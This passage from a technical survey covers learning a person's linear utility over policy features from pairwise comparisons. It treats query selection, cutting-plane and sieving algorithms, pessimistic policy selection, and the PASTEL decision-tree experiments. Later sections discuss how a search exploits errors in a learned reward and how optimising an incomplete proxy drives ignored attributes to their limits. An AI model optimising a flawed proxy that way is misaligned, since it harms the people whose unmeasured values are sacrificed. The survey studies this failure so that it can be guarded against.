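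| Pair | Probability of first, if (4, 2) | Probability of first, if (2, 4) | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| C and D | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| B and A | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| B and D | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| B and an identical copy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Under volume removal, the pair C and D ties for the highest score with a pair of identical robots. Either answer to the identical pair has probability one half under both candidates, so it removes half of the probability without changing which candidate is more likely. Information gain scores the identical pair zero and selects C and A. With noisy answers, C and A provide about three times as much information as B and A because their feature difference is twice as large, which makes the answers more consistent. Without noise, C and A would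 be no better than B and A, because both pairs have the same threshold.

In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) use information gain because earlier work had found that volume removal can fail and that information gain gives consistently better results. Both rules select each question without planning later ones, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable.

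Even looking one question ahead can be slow. After each answer, the person waits while the learner updates its samples and searches for the next pair, and participants in an earlier robotics study raised concerns about the speed. Biyik and colleagues therefore select several questions at once, which also lets people who share the same preferences answer in parallel. But later questions in a batch can't use the answers to earlier ones. Choosing the highest-scoring pairs one by one could also fill the batch with near-duplicates, such as the three pairs among A, B and C. Biyik and colleagues use a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours dissimilar items, to select questions that are both informative and different from each other.

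Optimal design can choose all the pairs before the first answer. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which is the sum of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the comparisons. This is the curvature matrix from the Laplace approximation without the penalty, and its inverse approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. An A-optimal design minimises the sum of the weights' variances, a D-optimal design minimises the volume of their joint uncertainty region, and a V-optimal design minimises the average variance of the predictions.

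A learner might have ten comparisons of the decision trees whose depth and number of leaves almost always increase together, five with a feature difference of (1, 0.9) and five with (0.9, 1). If p is close to 1/2 in every pair, another comparison with (1, 0.9) reduces the sum of the two variances by 8 percent. A comparison with (0.5, −0.5) reduces it by 91 percent, despite the smaller difference, because it separates the effect of depth from that of the number of leaves.

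The design depends on p, which depends on the weights the learner is trying to estimate. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) replaces each p with 1/2, its average under a prior that favours neither option. The learner can then compute the design from the features alone, but the design ignores how predictable each answer is, so it may favour pairs in which one option is clearly better. In the paper's text-to-image experiments, this approach needed fewer questions than random selection. The answers came from simulated users, including a language model.

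### Cutting planes followed by sieving

Cutting-plane methods also use the geometry of the version space. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses a cutting-plane method as the first phase of a two-phase algorithm for nonnegative weights.

The algorithm finds a central point of the version space, roughly the point farthest from all its boundaries. It then constructs two feature profiles that have equal utility at this point and differ in the direction where the version space is widest. A feature profile is a list of feature values that need not belong to an existing policy. The cut passes through the centre whichever profile the person prefers. If the person may err when the utilities are within δ of each other, the algorithm shifts every cut by δ to avoid removing the true weights.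 If the person answers "too close to call", the algorithm keeps only the weights that put the two utilities within δ of each other.

This usually works quickly, and the size of the final version space shows how accurate the estimate is. But the number of questions has no limit known in advance, and progress can stall when the estimate must be very precise. The second phase, called sieving, adds such a limit.

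Sieving looks for the weights by looking for the person's favourite profile, because among all profiles of length 1, the one with the highest utility points in the same direction as the weight vector. The algorithm starts with a grid of candidate profiles that covers all possible directions. In each round, the person sorts a random sample of candidates through pairwise comparisons, and the algorithm uses the order to eliminate candidates outside the sample.

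In the delivery robot example, suppose the person prefers C to B. Robot B has 0.3 more speed and 0.4 less smoothness than C, so the person has rejected that trade. With a linear utility, they would also reject half of it, 0.15 more speed for 0.2 less smoothness. A robot with speed 0.45 and smoothness 0.6 has 0.15 more speed than C but 0.3 less smoothness, so it must also be worse than C. The algorithm can eliminate it without asking another question.

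In expectation, each round eliminates at least half of the candidates, and the total number of questions is O(d² log²(1/ε) · log(d log(1/ε))). Running the cutting planes first for at most T questions adds at most T to this bound and lets the algorithm discard candidates that could not be the favourite under any weights still in the version space.

Zilberstein and colleagues also prove that, without noise, any method that always reaches accuracy ε needs at least a constant times d log(1/ε) questions in the worst case. About (1/ε)^(d−1) possible weight vectors are too far apart to share an estimate, so each needs its own sequence of answers. With three possible answers per question, Q questions produce at most 3^Q sequences, so Q must be at least about (d − 1)log₃(1/ε). For six features and ε = 0.05, this is about 14 questions if the constant is 1. The binary search of Ge and colleagues comes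 close to this limit, while the guarantee for sieving is much weaker.

So few comparisons can be enough because the utility is linear. If utility could be any function that never decreases as a feature improves, even finding the outcome with the highest combined utility for two people could take a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with d.

Zilberstein and colleagues tested the methods in simulation with six features, 20 random weight vectors per accuracy target and at most 250 questions. Random pairs never reached the target. Sieving alone needed more than 100 questions for the more precise targets, and cutting planes alone needed up to about 50. The combined algorithm needed fewer questions than either, and nearly the same number as the binary search of Ge and colleagues. It also needed fewer than a method based on minimax regret, which looks for the option with the smallest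 worst-case loss.

They then added noise by shifting one option's utility by a random amount of up to δ before each answer. The binary search lost the most accuracy, and the combined algorithm had 30 percent less error. With δ = 0.1, the combined algorithm's error stayed below 0.35, or about 20 degrees between the true and estimated weights. The comparison favours methods that tolerate small mistakes, because a simulated user never makes an error when the utilities differ by more than δ. Under Bradley–Terry noise, a person occasionally chooses a much worse option, so cuts shifted by δ could still remove the true weights.

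### When random pairs are good enough

The advantage of choosing pairs depends largely on how consistent the answers are. In the two-feature example without noise, ten pairs chosen to halve the range of t each time narrow it to 0.001, while ten random pairs with evenly spread thresholds leave a range of about 0.18 on average.

If the answers are so noisy that each is almost a coin flip, p(1 − p) is close to 0.25 for every pair, and how informative a pair is depends only on its feature differences. For features spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, random pairs have a mean squared difference of 1/6 on each feature. A designer who could use the largest possible differences in every pair, with balanced signs, would raise this to 1, so random pairs would need about six times as many answers for the same precision. For features that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the mean squared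 difference is 1/2, and random pairs would need about twice as many.

Random pairs are therefore a reasonable choice when answers are noisy and easy to collect, and the features vary independently. They can also be enough when the learner only has to predict answers to similar pairs. They are a poor choice when features are correlated, as depth and leaves are, because most random pairs repeat the same trade-off.

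### Finding the weights through value ratios

Shao and colleagues instead compare only policies that the agent can follow. They assume that doing nothing is one of the agent's options and that it scores zero on every feature. This gives utility a natural zero, so it makes sense to say that one policy is worth half as much as another.

The learner first computes the best policy for each feature and asks the person to compare them. The winner becomes the benchmark. The learner then adds policies whose feature vectors each point in a new direction, until the set, called the basis policies, covers every direction the available policies can reach. Finding the additional policies requires no answers from the person, so the learner can reuse them for everyone with the same benchmark. The basis policies should differ strongly from each other, since the person may be unable to tell similar ones apart.

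The learner next measures the utility of each basis policy as a fraction of the benchmark's. Suppose the benchmark, C, has a utility of 4.2 and the other basis policy, A, has a utility of 2.2. The person compares A with a robot that follows C on some days and stays parked on the others. If the robot follows C on half of the days, its utility is 2.1, so the person prefers A. If it follows C on 75, 62.5 or 56.25 percent of the days, the person prefers it to A. At 53.125 percent, its utility is 2.23, and a person with a threshold of 0.05 finds the two indistinguishable.

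After these five comparisons, the learner sets 0.53125 × θ·f_C equal to θ·f_A. This gives smoothness a weight 1.96 times that of speed, close to the true ratio of 2. With d features, the method needs O(d log(d/ε)) comparisons, where ε is the person's threshold. For one version of the method, the upper bound on the loss from choosing a policy with the estimated weights grows as d^(13/6) · ε^(1/3). If the person could detect differences eight times smaller, this bound would halve. Doubling the number of features would make it about 4.5 times as large.

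Doing nothing doesn't always score zero. A parked robot causes no jolts, so the designer would have to define smoothness so that staying parked earns no credit. People also have to compare a reliable robot with one that is unavailable on almost half the days. Someone who dislikes unpredictability would undervalue the part-time robot, which would distort the ratio.

### Feature tables, runs and the policy itself

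Few people could judge a policy from a list of every state and the action taken in it, even though such a list describes the policy completely. Shao and colleagues give the example of a car, whose safety would be hard to judge this way. They propose showing a small set of runs instead, with a weight for each, and prove that d + 1 weighted runs are always enough to reproduce a policy's d average feature values exactly.

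This follows from Carathéodory's theorem. A policy's average features are a weighted average of the features of its runs, and in d dimensions, at most d + 1 of those runs are needed to produce the same average. To avoid listing every possible run, the algorithm builds the runs one step at a time. After each step, it removes unnecessary runs and adjusts the remaining weights so the averages stay correct.

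The weights in this display are not the true frequencies of the runs. Suppose a robot has four kinds of run and two features, distance and jolts:

| Metres | Jolts | True share | Display 1 | Display 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| 40 | 2 | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| 30 | 6 | 20% | 30% | – |
| 20 | 7 | 10% | – | 30% |

All three columns of percentages average 40 metres and 2.9 jolts, but Display 1 omits the worst kind of run and Display 2 makes it look three times as common as it is. These errors don't matter if the person cares only about the averages, as the model assumes, but someone who worries about the worst runs could reach the wrong conclusion from either display. Adding a feature for the share of runs with at least seven jolts would fix this example, because only the true shares would then match all three averages.

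Showing a random sample of runs would avoid these distorted frequencies but could miss rare events. If a robot crashes in 1 percent of its runs, a random sample of 20 runs has an 82 percent chance of containing no crash. A weighted set must include at least one run with a crash if the crash rate is one of the features.

Feature tables show the averages explicitly. In Zilberstein and colleagues' interface, each row shows one outcome under two heart transplant policies and the difference between them. In one example, the second policy raises a measure of survival on the waiting list from 53.5 to 67.4 percent and lowers the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year from 77.1 to 75.2 percent. The interface also converts these changes into 692 fewer deaths and 95 fewer transplants per year. The person can choose either policy or "too close to call".

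Zilberstein and colleagues argue that people should judge such outcomes and leave the design of the policy to optimisation. They think that asking which of two patients should receive a heart confuses the system's goals with the means of achieving them. The argument is strong when people care only about results. But some also care about how a policy makes decisions, such as whether it considers a patient's age, and they can't express this by comparing tables of outcomes unless the designer adds it as a feature.

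| Display | What the person can judge | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature table | The size of each listed trade-off | Anything that is not a listed feature |
| Random runs | Behaviour, including properties nobody measured | Rare events and accurate averages |
| Weighted runs | Behaviour, with correct average features | How often each kind of run really happens |
| The policy itself | Its rules, its size and the inputs it uses | The consequences of following it |

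A table works well when designers trust the features and want to estimate their weights, because the person responds to exactly the numbers in the regression. But it can also make an incomplete feature set look sufficient. If the table omits loudness, loudness can't affect the answers, even if the person would reject the robot after hearing it. Showing runs of the policies lets omitted features affect the choice, but the model will treat their effects as noise or attribute them to the listed features. A small decision tree can be shown next to its feature table, which is useful when people care about both its rules and its results.

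### Profiles that no policy can achieve

Both the binary search and the cutting planes assume that the learner can ask about any trade-off it needs, but existing policies may not offer it. The four delivery robots have only four different thresholds, so comparing them can never narrow t to between 0.40 and 0.45. Zilberstein and colleagues solve this by asking about hypothetical profiles that perhaps no current policy can achieve. Requiring every profile to have length 1 also rules out dominated pairs, because a profile that is at least as good on every feature and better on one would be longer.

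Hypothetical profiles are most useful when the set of policies will change. In heart transplantation, donor supply and clinical practice change over time, and accurate weights can score policies that become possible later. For a fixed set of policies, that accuracy may be unnecessary. Any t between 0.33 and 0.50 ranks the four robots in the same order, so narrowing the range further wouldn't change the choice.

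The learner can only show hypothetical profiles as tables, because there is no policy to inspect or watch in action. People may also find it hard to take an impossible combination seriously, such as a robot that moves at maximum speed with no jolts. If utility is not quite linear, weights that fit answers about extreme profiles may be wrong for the policies that exist. Zilberstein and colleagues avoid extreme profiles in the first phase by making small changes around the current central estimate.

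A learner can also run the sieving phase on the feature vectors of real or simulated policies. Every question is then about something that could happen, and the learner is guaranteed to find a nearly best policy in that set, but not to learn accurate weights.

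## Choosing or generating a policy with the estimated weights

Once the learner has an estimate θ̂, it searches for the policy with the highest estimated utility θ̂·f. It can score every policy in a fixed set, compute the best policy directly if every feature is a sum over time steps, or search among new policies if some features aren't. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so only the direction of θ̂ matters and choosing a policy doesn't require the value of β.

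### Picking from a fixed set

With a fixed set, the learner computes θ̂·f for each policy and takes the highest. Small errors in the weights can change the winner. Suppose that a person's true weights on speed and smoothness are θ* = (0.6, 0.4), the estimate is θ̂ = (0.5, 0.5), and there are two robots to choose from:

| Policy | Speed | Smoothness | Estimated utility θ̂·f | True utility θ*·f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
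| F | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.66 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.60 |

The learner picks G, which costs the person 0.06 of utility. This loss has two parts:

θ*·(f_F − f_G) = (θ* − θ̂)·(f_F − f_G) − θ̂·(f_G − f_F) = 0.085 − 0.025 = 0.06.

The 0.085 is the error in the estimated difference between the robots, and the 0.025 is G's lead under the estimate. The learner picks the wrong robot only if the error exceeds the lead, so a policy that leads by a wide margin is a safe choice even when the weights are rough estimates. If the estimated weights sum to 1, the learner would have picked F with any weight on speed above 0.53.

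Some policies can't score highest under any nonnegative weights, even though no other policy dominates them. A robot with speed 0.65 and smoothness 0.5 is smoother than F and faster than G, but F or G always scores higher. Someone who would choose this compromise over both has a utility that isn't linear in the two features.

An error in a weight does little harm if the available policies hardly differ on that feature. Shao and colleagues rely on this in their proof. Their method might use three basis policies with feature vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, η), where η is tiny. The third weight is then almost impossible to estimate, so a bound based on the distance between θ̂ and θ* would be useless. But the method selects each basis policy for its large component in a new direction. If the largest it can find is η, no policy has much of the third feature, so a wrong weight on it changes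 the utilities very little.

Noise in the features themselves is a separate problem. Suppose 100 policies earn the same average reward, and the learner estimates each one from 25 runs whose rewards have a standard deviation of 100. Each estimate then has a standard error of 20, and the highest estimate will be about 50 points too high on average. The learner can correct this by rerunning the top few policies and choosing among them using only the new runs.

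### Solving for the best policy

If every feature is a total over steps, the weights combine the features into a single reward, θ̂·r(s, a), and the learner can use ordinary reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues suggest value iteration, which works backwards from the last step of a run. In each state, it picks the action that maximizes the sum of the immediate reward and the highest expected later reward.

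Suppose a delivery robot has two steps left, and the estimated weights are 0.1 per metre and −1 per jolt. It first takes one of two corridors to the lobby, where the best final action is worth 3 if the lobby is clear and 1 if it is crowded. Neither corridor causes a jolt. Corridor A covers 20 metres and leads to a crowded lobby 80 percent of the time, so it is worth 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.4. Corridor B covers 15 metres and leads to a clear lobby 90 percent of the time, so it is worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.3. The robot should therefore take corridor B.

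Computation grows with the number of steps times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For 50 steps, 4 actions and 1,000 states, this is about 200 million basic operations, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. For a new person with different weights, the learner only has to change the reward and solve again.

Value iteration requires a model of how actions lead from state to state, though Shao and colleagues note that the learner can use an approximate one. It also doesn't account for policy features that aren't totals over steps. If the person wants a small decision tree, for example, value iteration may return a table with a separate action for every state, so the learner has to search for a suitable policy another way.

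### Why a search drifts away from the comparisons

A search proposes policies, measures their features and keeps those with high estimated utility. That estimate is the true utility plus an error:

θ̂·f = θ*·f + (θ̂ − θ*)·f.

A search can raise the estimated total by finding better policies or by finding policies whose utility the estimate exaggerates, and the total doesn't show which has happened. The error can be largest where the person has compared few policies, because few answers have corrected the weights there, so a search can end up choosing a policy that nobody has tested.

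This can happen with the trees whose depth and number of leaves nearly always increase together. If the true weights are (−1, −1) and the estimate is (0, −2), the learner predicts the utility difference to within 0.1 for every pair the person has seen. A search under this estimate ignores depth and favors trees with fewer leaves. It can reduce the number of leaves by using a long chain of tests, each with one branch that ends immediately. A chain of depth 10 has only 11 leaves, while a full tree of depth 4 has 16. A tree that is two standard deviations deeper than average, with one standard deviation fewer leaves, has an estimated utility of 2 but a true utility of −1.

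Zhu and colleagues connect this kind of failure to a 2022 finding by Gao and co-authors that the true reward first rises and then falls as a system trains against a learned reward.

### Choosing pessimistically

The pessimistic rule of Zhu and colleagues scores a policy by the lowest utility that is still plausible given the answers. It considers every weight vector θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ ≤ κ, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the comparisons and κ is the error the learner wants to guard against. The lowest utility among them is

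θ̂·(f − v) − κ · √((f − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − v)).

The vector v contains the features of a reference policy. It is included because comparisons reveal only differences in utility. The penalty is larger when the comparisons give less information about the difference in utility between the policy and the reference. If Σ has no inverse, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it. A learner with a Laplace approximation can get a similar score by taking the estimated difference in utility and subtracting, say, two of its standard deviations.

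For the trees, take an average tree as the reference and set κ to 0.1:

| Tree | Depth | Leaves | Estimated utility | Penalty | Pessimistic score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of tests | 2 | −1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Small tree | −0.9 | −0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

A greedy learner picks the policy with the highest estimated utility, which is the chain, and loses 2.8. The pessimistic learner picks the small tree. It scores the chain at the chain's true utility because the true weights happen to lie exactly at the edge of the plausible set.

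If the plausible set contains θ*, the loss from a pessimistic choice is at most twice the penalty on the best policy. The chosen policy's true utility is at least its pessimistic score, which is at least as high as the best policy's pessimistic score. That score is below the best policy's true utility by at most twice its penalty. If the small tree is the best available policy, the loss is at most about 0.2.

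The comparisons therefore need to cover only the best policy well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a greedy choice needs good coverage of every policy because a poor option with very few samples can look best by luck, even if a much better one has plenty of data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) uses a similar penalty for learned rewards that need not be linear.

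Zhu and colleagues construct an example in which more data never fixes the greedy choice. In terms of robots, one feature could record whether the robot cuts through the kitchen, with a true weight of −1, and another whether it chimes at corners, with a weight of 0.1:

| Robot | Kitchen | Chime | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

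All comparisons except one are between robots 1 and 2. Both cut through the kitchen, so comparing them gives no information about the kitchen's weight. The remaining comparison is between robots 2 and 3, and the person picks robot 2 by mistake 27 percent of the time. When that happens, the learner infers that the person likes robots in the kitchen, picks robot 1 or 2, and loses at least 1. With many comparisons, the average loss is about 0.27, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons. With robot 3 as the reference, the pessimistic rule heavily penalises both kitchen robots, and its loss shrinks towards zero.

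The choice of reference matters a great deal. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common feature vector in the data. In their example, this would be robot 2, which appears in every comparison. Robots 3 and 4 would then receive the large penalty, because only one answer supports leaving the kitchen, and the learner would choose a kitchen robot even if that answer was correct. A better reference is a policy the person already finds acceptable, such as the one in use. Language model developers often use a similar safeguard, penalising a model for moving far from its original behaviour.

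Pessimism also gives worse results when the greedy choice would have been right. If the learner's posterior is correct, a policy with features f has expected utility E[θ]·f, so choosing by the average weights gives the best result on average. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) confirms this with simulations in which greedy choices did better than pessimistic ones, averaged over many problems drawn from the prior.

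*Depth or Description?* (2026) compares several rules for selecting policies that decide what information to gather. When the data matched the conditions of use, the greedy rule found the best policy in 107 of 108 cases. A pessimistic rule lost 0.10 to 0.25 in value, depending on the amount of data, because its penalty grew with the size of the policy's tree. Choosing by replaying the candidates on held-out data never did worse than either rule.

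These experiments did not involve human preferences, but the learner can do something close to testing on held-out data by asking the person to compare the finalists directly, including the pessimistic choice and the greedy one. A few such questions would reveal many of the errors that a search exploits. The learner could also ask them throughout the search, not only at the end.

### How PASTEL combines questions and search

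PASTEL (Preference Aligned Selection of Trees via Evolutionary Learning), by Milani and colleagues, alternates between asking questions and generating decision trees, so that the new trees can appear in later questions.

The idea of alternating is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, list a 2003 method called IEM that learned a weighted sum from pairwise comparisons during an evolutionary search. Another reason they give for alternating is that people may know too little about a problem at the start to give reliable preferences, and seeing what is feasible helps them decide what they want. Milani and colleagues describe PASTEL as the first algorithm to use preference feedback in training interpretable reinforcement learning policies.

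PASTEL needs some trees to start with. It trains an expert policy for reward alone, then uses a modified version of VIPER, an imitation-learning algorithm in which the expert corrects a decision tree's mistakes. Milani and colleagues run VIPER with several maximum depths and keep every tree it produces along the way, which gives more variety than keeping only the best. The feature map then computes four features for each tree, and the program sets up its three parallel estimates of the weights. Each round has six steps:

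1. Remove every dominated tree.
2. Choose a pair from the remaining trees.
3. Ask the user which of the two they prefer.
4. Update all three estimates with the one-step update.
5. For each estimate, run an evolutionary search for trees with high θ̂·f.
6. Combine the trees from the three searches.

After the last question, each estimate counts as one vote for a tree, and the program breaks ties at random. The user can see which tree each estimate counted toward, along with the trees' features and the learned weights.

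The Pareto filter in the first step can greatly reduce the number of possible questions. With 1,000 trees and two unrelated features, about seven or eight trees are undominated on average, which leaves about 25 pairs to consider instead of 499,500. The reduction is smaller with more features or when the features conflict. Quadt and colleagues note that with many objectives, nearly every solution is undominated.

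The evolutionary search in the fifth step works as follows. The program draws a few trees at random and makes the one with the highest θ̂·f a parent. It picks a second parent in the same way. With a set probability, it swaps a randomly chosen branch of one parent with a branch of the other. It then changes a random node in each tree in one of three ways:

- It replaces the node's test or action with a random one.
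- It rebuilds the branch below the node by imitation learning, using the data that reach that node.
- It replaces the whole branch with a single action.

The program measures the features of the new trees and repeats the process until it has a full new generation. After a fixed number of generations, it adds the undominated new trees to the candidates for the next question. None of these steps requires a gradient, which decision trees don't have. If a policy has gradients, Milani and colleagues suggest using existing preference-based reinforcement learning methods instead.

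Each search starts again from the initial trees, which is slower but limits the influence of poor early estimates on later generations. Milani and colleagues report about one minute per search and about five minutes for a run with 20 questions. Both times can be right only if the program doesn't search after every answer, and Milani and colleagues do mention spacing the searches out.

### What the query rule favours

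To choose a pair, PASTEL calculates what each of its three estimates would become if the user picked the first tree and if they picked the second. It then selects the pair for which these two hypothetical estimates have the lowest cosine similarity, averaged over the three. Milani and colleagues interpret a low similarity as uncertainty about the answer, but the algebra shows that it mostly measures something else.

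Let x be the feature difference, p the predicted probability that the user picks the first tree and α the step size. The two hypothetical estimates are

θ̂₁ = θ̂ + α(1 − p)x and θ̂₂ = θ̂ − αpx,

so that

θ̂₁ − θ̂₂ = α(1 − p)x + αpx = αx.

The two estimates always differ by the step size times the feature difference, because the probability cancels. The probability only determines how much of that distance each answer accounts for, and the less expected answer causes the larger change.

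The angle between the two estimates depends on the direction of x. If x is parallel to θ̂, both answers only change the length of the estimate (unless the step is large enough to reverse it), and the angle is zero. If x is perpendicular to θ̂, the answers turn the estimate to opposite sides. For small steps, the angle in radians is approximately

α‖x_⊥‖ / ‖θ̂‖,

where x_⊥ is the part of x perpendicular to θ̂. The rule therefore favours pairs with a large difference in that part. With θ̂ = (0.5, 0.5) and α = 0.1:

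| Feature difference x | Predicted probability p | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, −0.45) | 0.49 | 4.9° |
| (0.9, −0.1) | 0.60 | 5.8° |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.62 | 0° |

The first row compares robots F and G, which are almost equally likely to be chosen. The rule ranks the pair in the second row higher because its perpendicular difference is larger, even though its answer is more predictable. The pair in the third row is almost equally predictable but scores worst, because one policy is better on both features by the same amount. The query rule therefore avoids some dominated pairs even without the Pareto filter.

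Large perpendicular differences are usually informative because they test the trade-offs that determine the direction of θ̂. But the rule doesn't account for which differences earlier questions have covered, so it can keep testing one trade-off while another remains unknown. It is also sensitive to units. Two trees can differ by up to 1,023 leaves but by at most 1 on a yes-or-no feature, so without scaling, the rule will tend to choose pairs of trees that differ greatly in size.

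PASTEL's three estimates were inspired by query by committee, a method in which the learner asks questions on which the committee's members disagree. PASTEL, however, compares each estimate only with its own possible updates, so disagreement between the estimates doesn't directly affect which pair it selects.

### Simulated users on CartPole and PotholeWorld

Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL on two tasks. In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, based on the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. In PotholeWorld, a car chooses between three lanes to avoid potholes. A decision tree can earn the highest possible reward in both tasks.

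| Feature | Range in CartPole | Range in PotholeWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 to 500 | −170 to 49.95 |
| Depth | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Number of leaves | 1 to 1,024 | 1 to 1,024 |
| Explanation feature | Whether the tree tests a given input | Whether the tree takes a given action |

The users were simulated, with 35 weight vectors per task and three random seeds for each vector, making 105 runs per task. The weights are multiples of 0.25 whose absolute values sum to 1. Ignoring signs, exactly 35 such vectors are possible with four features, so each feature apparently had the same sign for every user. Only one of the 35 users gives weight to all four features, and 15 give no weight to reward.

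PASTEL used 20 questions in CartPole and 40 in PotholeWorld. Milani and colleagues scored the chosen tree by its true utility on a scale from 0 to 1. They set the top of the scale by running the same evolutionary search with the true weights θ*, and the bottom by running it with −θ*. A score of 1 therefore means that the tree is as good as the best one this search finds with the true weights, though a different kind of search might find a better one.

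The two baselines were the highest-reward tree from VIPER and Randomized Dueling Preference Selection (RDPS), which compares the current favourite with random alternatives. PASTEL scored substantially higher than either baseline on both tasks. In PotholeWorld, RDPS started with strong choices but improved little with more questions. However, it was faster than PASTEL, taking about one minute for 20 questions.

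The advantage over VIPER is unsurprising, since 15 of the 35 users don't care about reward at all. Milani and colleagues learned more by removing parts of PASTEL one at a time. The table gives average scores with their standard errors:

| Version | PotholeWorld | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Full PASTEL | 0.977 ± 0.004 | 0.987 ± 0.003 |
| No new trees | 0.935 ± 0.004 | 0.887 ± 0.020 |
| All questions first, then one search | 0.716 ± 0.047 | 0.986 ± 0.003 |
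| No Pareto filter | 0.967 ± 0.005 | 0.964 ± 0.008 |
| Random questions | 0.971 ± 0.005 | 0.988 ± 0.003 |

The largest drop is in PotholeWorld, from 0.977 to 0.716, when all of PASTEL's questions come before the search. Milani and colleagues explain that the initial trees cover the good policies poorly, so all 40 questions are about inferior trees and the search then uses a poor estimate of the weights. In CartPole, the initial trees are varied enough for PASTEL to learn the weights, and separating the two phases makes no difference.

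In the PotholeWorld version with no new trees, the user also compares only the initial trees, but the final policy is one of those trees, and it scores 0.935. Adding a search to the same kind of evidence lowered the score by 0.22, probably because the search found trees outside the range of the comparisons, where the estimate was wrong. Generating policies therefore helped only when the user could also compare the new ones. A pessimistic search might have avoided some of this loss, but Milani and colleagues did not test one.

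Choosing questions at random changed the scores by only −0.006 and +0.001, which is within the range of chance, so the experiment gives no evidence that the query rule is better than random selection. The random questions still came from the filtered set, which may already have contained mostly useful pairs. Removing the filter lowered the score by 0.010 in PotholeWorld and 0.023 in CartPole, and only the CartPole drop is clearly larger than chance would explain. The filter's main benefit may be that it leaves the user fewer trees to inspect.

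### Limits of the experiment

The simulated users choose according to a linear utility over the same four features that PASTEL measures, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a real person also cares about something else. The users also never change their minds, which Milani and colleagues list as a limitation. If each feature's weight had the same sign for every user, the experiment also didn't test the Pareto filter on someone who likes a property that the designer counted as bad. The filter could remove that person's favourite tree before the first question.

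The experiment also doesn't isolate the gain from sharing information between policies, because neither baseline combines a Bradley–Terry table with the same search. A table couldn't guide that search, since it has no score for a newly generated tree, but it could serve as a baseline for the version of PASTEL that generates no new trees.

The tests of robustness to noise are also weaker than they appear. PASTEL scored higher than both baselines at β = 10, 30 and 50, but the "easy" to "hard" labels for these settings are reversed, and β = 10, the value used in the main experiment, is the noisiest of the three. If the best and worst trees differ by 1 in utility, a user with β = 10 would prefer the worst only about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real people make such mistakes far more often, so a useful test would include values of β well below 10.

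## When the features capture what a person values

Milani and colleagues assume that PASTEL's feature map is "known and sufficient to describe preferences", meaning that it captures everything about a policy that affects the person's choices. Their reason is that people judge policies by properties they can observe. Fitting a linear Bradley–Terry model to these features adds further assumptions, which makes four conditions in total:

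| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Complete features | If φ(π₁) = φ(π₂), then u(π₁) = u(π₂) |
| Linear utility | u(π) = θ·φ(π) |
| Uniform noise | P(π₁ ≻ π₂) depends only on u(π₁) − u(π₂) |
| One set of weights | The same θ lies behind every answer |

Each condition can fail while the others hold, and each failure distorts the estimate in a different way.

### Complete features

If the features are complete, two policies with equal features are equally good to the person. Utility can still be any function of the features. If the features are speed and smoothness, the condition fails when two robots match on both but one passes much closer to people and the person cares about that distance.

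Suppose a person's utility is speed + 2 × safety margin, where the safety margin is the room that the robot leaves around people, and nobody measures it. Among the robots in the comparisons, each extra unit of speed comes with 0.3 less safety margin on average. A robot that is one unit faster then gains 1 from its speed and typically loses 0.6 from its smaller margin, so the estimated weight on speed is about

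1 + 2 × (−0.3) = 0.4.

This is exact for linear regression and approximate for logistic regression, where variation in safety unrelated to speed acts as extra response noise. If that variation adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the utility difference, the weight shrinks by about another sixth, to 0.33.

A weight of 0.4 predicts correctly as long as speed and safety keep moving together. It goes wrong for policies that break the pattern:

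| Change from the current robot | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed +1, safety −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Speed +1, safety unchanged | 0.4 | 1 |
| Speed +1, safety −1 | 0.4 | −1 |

If safety fell by 0.6 per unit of speed instead of 0.3, the estimated weight on speed would be −0.2, and a person who likes speed would appear to dislike it.

More comparisons of the same kind only make the 0.4 more precise. Comparisons in which speed and safety vary independently would move the weight on speed towards its true value of 1, but the predicted gain for the dangerous robot in the last row would also rise to 1, because the model has no weight on safety. An omission like this causes the fixed error b² in the earlier comparison of features with a table of scores.

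### What happens when a search optimises an incomplete utility

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent that optimises some of the things a person values and ignores the rest. In its model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and the person's utility is continuous and increases with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so eventually they cannot all be raised at once. Each attribute has a lower limit. The agent receives a proxy utility function that increases with J < L of the attributes and does not depend on the others.

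If the optimisation settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its lower limit, because otherwise lowering it further would free resources for an attribute that the proxy includes.

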